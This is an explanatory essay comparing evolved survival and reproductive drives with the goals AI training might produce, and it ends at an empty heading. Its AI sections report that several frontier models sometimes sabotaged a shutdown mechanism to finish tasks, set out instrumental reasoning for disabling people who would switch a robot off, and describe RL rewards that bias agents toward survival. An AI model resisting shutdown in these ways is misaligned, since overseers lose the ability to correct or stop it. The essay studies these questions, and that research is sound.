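# Whether an AI's goals would resemble the reproductive drives of evolved organisms

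## Drives, goals and objectives

Animals avoid death and seek mates, and humans, who can reason about these drives, mostly do the same. Until recently, every intelligent thing people had encountered was an animal with such drives. Engineers now build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that converse, write software and plan, but these systems have no ancestors that had to survive and breed. This raises the question of whether a machine as intelligent as an animal or a person would want to survive and reproduce. The answer matters to the people who run AI systems because they need to be able to correct them, replace them and switch them off.

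Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of a few terms. *Natural selection* is change in a population because heritable variants differ in how many descendants they leave. When birds pick pale moths off dark bark and miss the dark ones, the next generation contains more dark moths, though no moth intended this. *Fitness* is the expected number of descendants or copies that a variant leaves. A dandelion whose seeds drift to open ground has higher fitness than one whose seeds drop into its own shade. A *drive* is a standing motivation, such as hunger, fear or sexual desire, that does not derive from another goal. The smell of bread makes a person want to eat without calculating calories. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) treats such motivations as stand-ins for selection. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it tastes bad, before the poison can kill it.

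An *optimiser* is a process or system that searches among options for those that score high on some measure, such as a navigation app comparing routes by travel time. A *training objective* is the measure developers use to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. For a spam filter, the measure might be the share of messages it sorts correctly. The filter need not have that share as a goal, just as a moth does not aim at fitness. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) cites earlier theoretical work on a more worrying possibility, that training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, with an internal objective different from the training objective.

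A *final goal* is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one that it pursues because it helps to reach another. Someone saving for a house wants the savings as a means, and may want to live in the house as a final goal. From outside, an instrumental goal can look much like a drive. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro used the name "basic AI drives" for tendencies that he expected in any advanced system unless its designers counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the name unhelpful because it suggests the inner urge that people feel. For example, most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble, but people would not call this a drive.

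### What intelligence leaves open

Bostrom argues against inferring a machine's motives from its intelligence, as people do when they expect a clever enough machine to value its own life. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He compares an artificial mind with an alien. Even a very strange alien presumably evolved, so it would be no great surprise if it cared about food, injury, predators and offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of those things, and Bostrom imagines one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

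The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't address how likely each one is, given how people actually build AI. Bostrom adds in a note that even builders who know how to make a system intelligent may find it hard in practice to give it a chosen goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong reading of the thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in any given environment, from a weak one, on which almost any pairing can exist in some environment. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version than Bostrom's and argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist both as mathematical idealisations and as physical machines.

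Heylighen thinks the thesis fails for language models because they learn knowledge and values together from human writing. Asked to continue the phrase "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly condemn the killing, because that is how people continue such a phrase. He also argues that no real system could separate its goals from its intelligence, because no computer could calculate the value of every possible course of action. In chess, about 30 possible moves a turn over 60 turns allow some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, so a player needs a sense of what matters before starting to search.

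The point about text is a good reason to expect something like human values in systems that learn from text. The point about computation is weaker. Chess programs do have filters that direct their search, but those filters help them win at chess, not survive or reproduce. An intelligent system needs some sense of relevance, but the argument gives no reason to think it must be a human one. Intelligence alone therefore gives no reason to expect that a system will or won't want to live. To judge that, we have to look at how developers make it.

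### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they are trained. Developers first gather and clean an enormous collection of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the word that the human author actually wrote more probable. This process runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The model can continue a recipe, or a sailor's last letter home from a sinking ship, in which case the text it writes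 may express a fear of death.

Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, such as radiological images for a medical system. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers that receive scores, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. The scores may reflect which answers people preferred in comparisons. In mathematics and programming, they can come from an automatic check that the result is right or the code works.

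Many developers then turn the model into an *agent* by adding software, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the system plans, acts, checks the result and acts again, with much less human oversight than a chatbot needs.

Neither the prediction score nor the usual rewards measure how long a model keeps running or how many copies of it exist. Heylighen emphasizes this, arguing that AI systems have acquired preferences from text and users but lack an organism's drive to maintain itself. If the electricity failed, the model would stop without trying to restore it. This fairly describes a chatbot that acts only when someone types to it. It applies less clearly to an agent with tools and a long task, because an interruption could prevent the agent from finishing what a user set it to do.

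### Three kinds of resemblance

Someone who reports that an AI "tried to survive" may mean that it behaved as if survival mattered, that it wanted survival as a means to something else, or that it wanted survival for its own sake. Experiments record the first of these. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* tested thirteen language models in more than 100,000 trials and found that several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out in one such test, and traced the sabotage to a misguided attempt to finish what the model treated as its main job. The resistance disappeared once the prompt stated that compliance with shutdown came first. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026)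 concludes more generally that such behaviour arises when a system with tools and some awareness of its situation pursues a goal, and that a survival instinct plays no part. The DeepMind result fits that reading, though it covers one model in one environment.

Altman puts the difference between the two kinds of wanting into mathematical form. Let time run in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. An agent that wants survival for its own sake acts so as to make the expected value of

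Σ γᵗ · aliveₜ

as large as possible, where aliveₜ is 1 if the agent is still running at step t and 0 if it is not, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. An agent that wants survival as a means maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · rₜ

where rₜ is the reward it receives at step t for whatever it is working on. Survival appears nowhere in this sum. It matters only because an agent that has stopped usually collects no more reward.

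Suppose one delivery robot values only delivering parcels, and another values staying on for its own sake. While parcels remain, both avoid their off switches, and an observer could not tell them apart. The first has no reason to stay on after the last delivery, and it would shut itself down if doing so got one more parcel delivered. The second would still avoid the switch. An experimenter can therefore distinguish them by removing whatever makes survival useful, but ordinary settings seldom separate the two motives so cleanly, and Altman concludes that behaviour alone is not a reliable guide. His method searches records of an agent's actions for a statistical signature of the difference. In small artificial grid worlds, it sorted agents with known objectives perfectly, but it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of one group of controls. Results from such simple worlds are also weak evidence about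 language models.

Sometimes an observer cannot tell whether an agent has a goal at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. A mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random do equally well there, and nobody can tell them apart.

Philosophers also disagree about how separate wanting is from behaving. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses accounts that tie the two closely together. For dispositionalists, wanting something consists largely in being disposed to act so as to get it. For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, it consists in behaving in ways that the desire would make rational. On these views, a simulated character that runs on a language model and plans a Valentine's Day party may really want to hold one. But both accounts consider a system's dispositions as a whole,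 so a single episode of sabotage would not be enough to establish a desire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that a model's outputs must be stable enough for the pursuit of a goal to be the best explanation of them. By that standard, resistance that disappears when someone rewords a prompt is poor evidence of a wish to survive, and somewhat better evidence of a wish, in this thin sense, to finish the task.

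*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares current tests of AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers misread what the apes were doing. The chimpanzee Nim, for example, produced a sixteen-sign "sentence" that was just a repeated request for an orange, and his trainers had been cueing him without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish *propensity*, the tendency to attempt something, from *capability*, the ability to do it. A system could have either without the other; it might know how to avoid shutdown, for instance, but show no tendency to try. They do not dismiss the worry that AI could come to resist shutdown, because agents already form goals that nobody gave them, as when a coding agent decides to download a software library, and staying switched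 on could in principle become another such goal.

### Surviving and reproducing

Survival and reproduction usually go together in animals, but they can conflict. A Pacific salmon dies after swimming upriver to spawn. A person can also fear death and have no wish for children. The two are even easier to separate in software. An AI system could copy itself as a backup in order to survive, or make a thousand copies to finish a task sooner, without any wish to have descendants. Bostrom points out that a program able to duplicate itself exactly may have little reason to protect any particular copy, but would have reason to preserve its goals. Copying also does not bring with it the courtship, jealousy and care of young that make up much of an animal's reproductive life.

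In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate self-preservation as "weakly plausible". But they rate autonomous replication, a system's copying of itself without human help, as "speculative", because the two replication studies they considered point in opposite directions. The ratings grade the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. They cover only systems available up to mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

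### Where a resemblance could come from

Four processes could give an AI something like these drives. Training might reward behaviour that happens to keep a system running, and so leave it with a tendency to behave that way. A system that reasons about how to achieve its goals might work out that it cannot finish a task once someone has switched it off. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different final goals favour the same instrumental goals. If people keep and copy some AI systems and abandon others, traits that make a system more likely to be copied may spread through later ones. A model that learns from human text may also reproduce the fear of death and other attachments expressed in it.

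An AI with no concern for its own survival could still treat human conditions as things to remove, in ways that help or harm the people who live with them. People build AI to solve problems, and they readily describe suffering, ageing and disability as problems. A *problem-resolving system* is an optimiser whose objective is to reduce the number or severity of states classed as problems. Heylighen retells a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about a system that has to maximise human happiness and measures it by counting smiles. Smiles are a *proxy*, something that usually accompanies what people want and that the system pursues in its place. The most efficient way to get more of them is to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. A count of people in pain has the same flaw, because it falls when medicine improves and also when there are fewer people.

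## How natural selection produces survival and reproductive drives

Animal drives are proxies too. Hunger usually accompanies a shortage of food, and before contraception, sexual desire usually accompanied a chance of offspring. These proxies exist because animals with them left more descendants than animals without them, not because anyone chose them.

### How a trait spreads

In a hypothetical population of 100 small mammals, half are wary of shadows overhead and half are bold. Hawks catch more of the bold ones, so each wary animal leaves three surviving offspring on average and each bold one leaves one. If, for simplicity, every animal has a single parent and inherits its temperament, the next generation contains 150 wary animals and 50 bold ones. The wary share rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

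George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a general formula for such changes. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z is the trait and w is relative fitness, an animal's number of offspring divided by the population average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when animals with more of the trait have more offspring. The second term averages the differences in the trait between parents and their offspring (Δz), weighted by fitness. It is zero in the example because offspring match their parents exactly.

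To work the example, score wary animals 1 and bold ones 0, so that the mean of z is 0.5. The average number of offspring is 2, which makes relative fitness 1.5 for the wary and 0.5 for the bold. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages:

(0.5 × 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0) − (1 × 0.5) = 0.25

If wary animals leave three times as many offspring as bold ones, and offspring inherit their parents' temperament, the wary share of the population rises from 50 to 75 per cent in one generation and to 90 per cent in the next. The second rise is smaller because selection needs variation, and fewer bold animals remain.

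Critics of the Price equation compare it with a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself, since it follows from the definitions of its terms, but he values it as a general definition of selection. That definition requires a trait and a count of offspring, but it doesn't require any animal to want offspring. The same arithmetic would describe the spread of a thicker coat or a fear of hawks.

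Selection does not always bring a population to the highest available fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reviews the standard biological result that, without mutation, average fitness can only rise. When mutation is frequent, however, a very fit type whose offspring mostly mutate into unfit ones can lose to a less fit type whose mutants do nearly as well as their parents.

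### Helping relatives

Relatives tend to carry the same heritable variants, so a variant can also spread by making an animal help its kin. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton published the condition for this, now known as Hamilton's rule:

rB > C

C is the fitness the helper loses, B is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is about 0.5 for full siblings and zero for two random members of the population. Fitness that includes effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness, is called *inclusive fitness*.

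*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) estimates the quantities in Hamilton's rule for birds in a Sheffield valley, where fieldwork began in 1994. Most nests fail, mainly because of predators. Pairs that lose a nest late in the season stop breeding for the year, and some of these birds then help feed another pair's chicks. Each helper adds an average of 0.292 male chicks that survive to join the breeding population. The average relatedness between helper and brood is 0.16, so the helper's share of this benefit is 0.292 × 0.16, or 0.0467. Another 0.0012 comes from the chicks' father, who works less and survives better. The total benefit of 0.0479 exceeds the helper's loss of 0.0287, in the same units, from its own lower chance of surviving to breed again.

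The best estimates therefore satisfy the rule, but they are less certain than they appear. Hatchwell and colleagues had to infer the cost, because helpers survived better than birds that declined to help. They find a cost only by assuming that the birds that declined were in poorer condition to begin with. The benefit is also uncertain. At the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the number of extra chicks, it would be about 0.019, less than the estimated cost.

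The birds do not calculate relatedness, cost or benefit. They recognise kin by calls learned while growing up and prefer to help where they have kin, yet many end up feeding unrelated chicks. Altruism can evolve even without such a preference. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) found that it evolved according to relatedness, cost and benefit in simulated foraging robots, which presumably had no affection for one another.

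Biologists disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. According to van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, they agree that the classical form works when the effects of each individual's behaviour are independent and add up. Often they don't add up. For example, two birds may drive off a hawk that neither could move alone. For such cases, van Veelen derives a family of rules with extra terms. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on his work, adds that simple linear models fail to capture much real cooperation. Both sides accept that helping can evolve even when it reduces the helper's own reproduction, but they disagree about how to calculate its effects.

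### Evolutionary reasons and mechanisms

On the night of 25 August, a warbler left the biologist Ernst Mayr's porch in New Hampshire and flew south. One explanation is that shortening days and a drop in temperature triggered its migration. Another is that its ancestors inherited the same behaviour and reproduced successfully. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* uses the example to show that, for Mayr, neither explanation requires the bird to have any goal, including reproduction.

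The first explanation describes a mechanism and the second an evolutionary reason. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen later divided each type of explanation in two, as *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) describes. Biologists studying a mechanism ask how it works and how it develops during an animal's life, while those studying its evolution ask what ancestral form it came from and what advantage it gave. Mayr's term for the evolutionary side, "ultimate causation", has caused confusion, and *More on how and why* proposes dropping it while still distinguishing between cause, function and history.

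When biologists speak of the purpose of a fear or a heart, they mean the effect that made earlier versions of it spread, not an intention. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, stresses that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about the past.

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides applied this distinction to the mind. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". They argue that to explain why someone salts her eggs, we should ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how that liking matched the body's needs when salt was hard to find, not how the salt increases her fitness. Some evolved mechanisms do pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but the goal is not to maximize fitness.

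In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides argue that present conditions cannot have caused a design that evolved earlier. If a behaviour still helps an animal to reproduce, they say, that is because its surroundings still resemble those of its ancestors. They are replying to Austin Hughes, whom they quote as arguing that a biological explanation of widespread present behaviour must appeal to how that behaviour contributes to inclusive fitness now.

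A chess program maximises its chances of winning by executing instructions, but an organism does not maximise fitness in the same way by executing adaptations. The difference appears when circumstances change. A good chess program responds to an unusual move by looking for a new way to win, but human taste does not adjust in this way. The LessWrong wiki entry *adaptation executors* points out that people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins do not begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Their taste evolved when calories were scarce, and it still favours calories.

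Animals can also mistakenly care for young that are not their own. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* reports that mothers in a wild population adopted about 3 per cent of the young over six years. The adoptive mothers were not close relatives, adoption did not improve the young's survival, and mothers stayed as close to adopted young as to their own. The most likely explanation is that a kangaroo mother recognises her joey poorly and looks after the one in her pouch, which for most of the species' history was nearly always her own.

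Tooby and Cosmides argue that a goal such as having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system. This seems too strong, since a person can adopt that goal deliberately, and a few prolific sperm donors appear to have done so. The more defensible claim is that evolution did not make this goal a drive. An animal can taste a berry immediately, but it has to act long before it can observe how many descendants the act will produce.

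### Taste, pain and fear as stand-ins

The psychologist Donald Campbell called certain internal mechanisms *vicarious selectors* because they stand in for natural selection, rejecting harmful actions before those actions kill the animal. Heylighen builds his account of values on this idea. In one of his examples, an animal spits out a bitter berry because it tastes unpleasant, without needing to know that eating it might leave the animal with fewer descendants.

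The simplest selectors need no brain. A bacterium that meets a falling concentration of food, or a rising concentration of poison, changes direction until conditions improve. Pain makes an animal pull back from something that is starting to damage its body. Fear acts earlier, before the damage begins. An animal that can imagine the consequences of stepping into a thorn bush will avoid it without feeling the thorns. Campbell saw these mechanisms as a nested hierarchy, in which the later ones anticipate the earlier ones and usually predict further ahead.

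On Heylighen's account, these selectors never combine into a single score. Hunger, pain and curiosity act on different parts of a problem and over different periods, which is why a hungry deer at the edge of a field can visibly hesitate between eating and fleeing. Each selector can also mislead the animal, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous. Selection removes animals that make such mistakes systematically, and over time it has added further checks, but only against dangers that recurred often enough.

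Heylighen describes the whole system as an organism's internal representation of the demands of fitness. This is useful shorthand, but it can mislead. Bitterness tracks certain chemicals and pain tracks tissue damage, but nothing in the animal needs to represent fitness itself. The drives can therefore persist when they no longer serve fitness.

### What intelligence evolved for

Intelligence evolved for the same kind of reason. As Tooby and Cosmides point out, plants and fungi do well without brains, and brains evolved only where their computations helped organisms survive and reproduce. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favors a large brain only if its benefits outweigh that energy use. Biologists disagree about which benefits led to the largest brains.

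One account is that the demands of getting food favored larger brains in primates. Ripe fruit is scattered and short-lived, so an animal that remembers which trees fruit in which month eats better than one that wanders. Other foods, such as nuts, have to be cracked open or otherwise extracted. DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). After accounting for body size and common ancestry, they found that fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters and that group size added little to predictions of brain size.

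In a second account, brains grew because of the demands of living in a group. A monkey gains by knowing who outranks whom, who repays favours and when a rival isn't looking. This knowledge helps it both deceive others and form alliances, so competition and cooperation could each have driven the growth of brains. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Robin Dunbar found that primate species with a relatively larger neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, live in larger groups.

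These results conflict, partly because the studies used different data. Powell, Isler and Barton reran such comparisons in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (2017) and found that several results changed with the dataset. Brain size was more consistently associated with ecological variables than with group size. But group size is a crude measure of social life, since a large herd can be socially simple and a pair of animals can have a demanding relationship. Correlations across species also cannot show, for example, whether a larger brain allowed a richer diet or a richer diet provided the energy for a larger brain.

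The third account applies mainly to humans, who depend on knowledge that no individual could work out alone. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills starved in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived. They had been eating nardoo, a local fern, without the preparation that makes it safe. If survival depends on knowledge passed down by others, selection favors those who learn well from others. Herrmann and colleagues tested this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, and far better on social tasks such as learning a solution by watching someone. The testers were human, which may have helped the children. Even so, greater general intelligence alone would not easily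 explain the result.

The accounts are compatible, since good foraging can supply the energy a large brain needs and learning from others can improve foraging. But they have different implications for what else evolved alongside intelligence. If rivalry drove the evolution of intelligence, the ability to plan and the desire for status evolved together in our ancestors. If foraging or cultural learning mattered more, the connection between being intelligent and wanting to dominate is looser, even in humans.

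### Survival as a means to reproduction

An animal that lives for a century but leaves no offspring or other relatives contributes no genes to the next generation. Selection therefore favors survival only to the extent that it aids reproduction, and favors reproduction when the two conflict.

A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting catches in the skin and tears out of her body. She would seldom have laid eggs anyway, and the nest she defends holds thousands of relatives. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* uses the classical form of Hamilton's rule to show that an act cannot spread if the helper loses more reproduction than the recipients gain, because relatedness cannot exceed 1. The bee's sting fits this limit, since she loses little reproduction by dying and may save much more among her relatives.

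Some animals give up survival to reproduce. Males of the antechinus, a mouse-sized Australian marsupial, spend a few weeks in frantic mating. Their stress hormones stay so high that their immune systems fail, and all of them die before their young are born. A male that mated less might live longer, but he would probably father fewer young in his one breeding season.

Ageing also shows that selection favours reproduction over survival. If accidents and predators kill a tenth of a population each year, whatever the animals' age, only about 12 per cent will reach the age of 20. A harmful genetic variant that takes effect at 20 does little damage to average reproduction, because most of its carriers have already bred or died. The biologist Peter Medawar used this reasoning to explain why selection fails to remove late-acting defects. George Williams added that a variant which improves early reproduction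 can spread even if it causes decline later.

The evidence supports the general argument better than one popular prediction, that animals in more dangerous places should age faster. Steven Austad found that opossums on an island with few predators aged more slowly than those on the mainland. But David Reznick and colleagues found that guppies from streams with many predators did not age faster. More deaths also leave more food for the survivors, which may affect how ageing evolves.

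Natural selection preserved the fear of death because animals that avoided danger usually had more young, but the fear can be intense without any thought of reproduction. A man of 80 who will have no more children may still want very much to live.

### Human fertility and the wish for descendants

Humans now provide the clearest test of whether reproductive drives are directed at reproduction. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates world fertility at about 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1960s. More than half of countries have fertility below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself without migration. South Korea recorded 0.75 in 2024. According to the World Health Organization, 874 million women of reproductive age used modern contraception in 2021.

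Sexual desire persists in these countries. It evolved because it led to reproduction, but contraception lets people satisfy it without having children. Writers on AI often cite this when they discuss whether a trained system will share the aim of its training. If people wanted descendants as such, wealth and medicine should have led them to have very large families. Men would also compete to donate to sperm banks, which offer genetic children at almost no cost, but few do.

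People do care about having children, and many couples go through years of fertility treatment to have a child who is genetically theirs. In a 14-country survey that the United Nations Population Fund published in 2025, 39 per cent of respondents named money as a limit on the size of their families, so low fertility partly reflects unmet wishes. But wanting two children to raise and love is different from wanting as many descendants as possible. Adoption also shows this difference. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* notes that people adopt unrelated children in both traditional and industrial societies, and that the evolutionary benefit, if any, remains unclear.

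Some researchers have suggested that having fewer children can increase fitness in the long run, because well-provided children might go on to have more children of their own. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Children from smaller families did better in education and income, and so did their own children. But people who had few children still had fewer descendants generations later, so in that population at least, parents who limited their families were not maximising their long-run fitness.

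Natural selection continues where contraception is easy to obtain, but sexual desire alone no longer leads to many births, so wanting children matters more. If differences in how much people want children are partly heritable, that wish could become stronger and more common over many generations, because people who have it tend to have more children.

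## How AI training differs from natural selection

No AI system has ancestors that escaped predators or raised young. Several scientists conclude from this that AI has no reason to fear being switched off.

### The argument from missing selection

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argue that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct along with their intelligence, but AI systems did not go through that process and so never needed the instinct. They reason similarly about dominance, comparing intelligence with horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate.

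The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asks why so few forecasters imagine an AI that can solve problems but has no wish to dominate anyone. He adds in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 book extract published in Popular Science, that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and carry off cattle.

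The comparison between AI and jets is weaker than it looks, because engineers decide what each part of a jet does, whereas the developers of a language model choose a training objective and use an algorithm to find parameters that score well on it. Training can therefore produce behaviour that nobody chose.

The argument that AIs lack a survival drive because they did not evolve by natural selection rules out only one cause of such a drive. In a 2019 debate recorded in *Fetch The Coffee!*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable a person who might switch it off before it finished, even if it had no survival instinct. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also reasoned from subgoals when asked whether Claude has a survival instinct. In *Review of Debate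 on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) thought that both sides in 2019 had failed to ask how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for an AI's objective, or that an AI learns to seek it.

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), revised in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler accepts that AI systems pursue goals and that some could act to preserve themselves. But he distinguishes *foundational* drives, which organise everything an animal does, from *contingent* agency, which arises only under particular conditions, such as some forms of reinforcement learning. He argues that present methods do not produce foundational survival drives by default, because developers select parameters, designs, training procedures and data for task performance and do not select whole systems for staying in existence.

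Unlike an organism, an AI system doesn't have to keep itself alive or reproduce, because people can copy it, start it for one job and stop it afterwards. Many applications combine dozens of models in this way, and Drexler thinks such an assembly has no lasting self to preserve. Whether this is true by default depends on what happens in a single step of training.

### What a training update records

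In reinforcement learning, a model faces a situation s, takes an action a and receives a reward R for the episode, meaning one run of a task from start to finish. In the basic method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, an algorithm then changes the model's parameters, written θ, as follows:

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the model gave the action it took. The gradient, ∇ log π, gives the direction in which to move each parameter to make that action more probable next time. The learning rate α is a small number that scales the move. If an episode contains many actions, the algorithm adds up one such term for each. A large reward makes the model much more likely to repeat what it did, a reward of zero changes nothing, and a negative reward makes the model less likely to repeat it. Developers' methods for language models refine this formula, for instance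 by comparing each reward with an average, but keep its basic form.

The training formula has no term for whether a model is switched off after training, and every reward the model received came from an episode that had already ended. Its parameters are stored in a file that stays the same when the computer stops, so an engineer can load the same model a year later. If she deletes the file, the model is gone, but no training update follows, so training has not weakened whatever tendencies in the model led her to delete it.

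When an owl catches a young vole, the vole leaves no offspring, so any heritable carelessness that exposed it becomes slightly rarer. Switching off an AI model after training does not change the model's tendencies in this way.

AI training also uses failure differently from natural selection. A program learning a video game may lose its character thousands of times, and training can adjust the same parameters after each loss. Drexler points out that even failed intermediate states add information in this kind of training, whereas a failed organism only removes its genes from future generations. Cats, for example, inherit caution about heights from ancestors that did not fall to their deaths.

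Drexler also stresses that a reward is an adjustment to parameters, not something a model collects and wants more of. In his example, learning to win a game did not make a system want to play often, or at all. The formula supports this point, because the training software starts every game and the model never chooses whether to play, so no update can strengthen that choice.

Pre-training gives a model even less opportunity to keep itself running than reinforcement learning does. The update has the same form, but the reward is fixed at 1 and the next word of the human author's text replaces the model's own action. The model may learn to write about survival, because people do, but its predictions don't affect what text comes next or how long the training lasts.

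### Rewards that grow with time

Reinforcement learning can reward continued operation when an agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step, an episode can last 10 steps, and the agent can end it after the third step by leaving through a door. The agent earns a total of 3 if it leaves then and 10 if it stays to the end.

To see what the formula does, let a single parameter θ control the choice, with the probability of staying equal to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the agent stays half the time. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 when it stays and −0.5 when it leaves. With a learning rate of 0.1, the updates are:

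stays: Δθ = 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = +0.50

leaves: Δθ = 0.1 × 3 × (−0.5) = −0.15

One episode of staying raises the probability of staying from 50 to about 62 per cent, while one episode of leaving lowers it to about 46 per cent. At first, each happens half the time, so θ rises by 0.175 per episode on average. After enough episodes, the agent almost always stays.

The covariance in Price's equation gives the same result. Score staying as 1 and leaving as 0. The average reward is 6.5, so the covariance between reward and staying is

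(0.5 × 10 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 × 0) − (6.5 × 0.5) = 1.75

which, multiplied by the learning rate, is 0.175. Training is therefore a kind of selection in the general sense that Gardner describes, with reward in place of offspring and actions in place of animals. It is too simple to say that nothing selected AI for survival. Training favours staying on if reward rises with staying on, as it does here. If both choices earned the same, training would push the agent in neither direction on average.

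Altman's two sums are also equal in this example. One counts the steps an agent survives and the other adds up the rewards it receives, and here the agent receives a reward of exactly 1 for each step it survives. The training objective is therefore survival itself, at least until the episode ends.

Researchers have run into this problem in practice, often in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns to copy an expert. In one common method, a second program rewards the agent according to how closely its behaviour resembles the expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes two biases that can result. If the reward is always positive, the agent can gain by continuing even when the task is to reach a goal and finish, which the paper calls *survival bias*. If the reward is always negative, the agent tends to end the episode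 as soon as it can, which is *termination bias*. Both biases arise because the software implicitly assigns zero reward to the end of an episode.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, reduces the problem to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter a third that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards prolonging the episode does well in the +1 version and badly in the −1 version. Researchers who tested it only in the +1 version could mistake the bias for skill.

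Designers can, without noticing, bias an agent against ending an episode. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) explains that a score of zero after the end makes every ending look bad to an agent whose other rewards are all positive. This is useful when the episode ended in failure, because the agent looks for ways to avoid it. But when the episode ended in success, the agent may pass up that success and keep searching for something better.

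A programmer can replace the agent's tendency to continue with a tendency to stop by changing one number, the reward per step, from +1 to −1. Leaving after three steps then gives a total reward of −3 and staying gives −10, so the same algorithm trains the agent to leave.

Even with a reward of +1 per step, the agent has learned only to avoid one door in a ten-step task. Nothing that happened after step 10 affected its reward. The agent might avoid an off switch as it avoids the door, or it might ignore the switch, and we cannot predict which from the formula.

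### How far the training of present agents has this form

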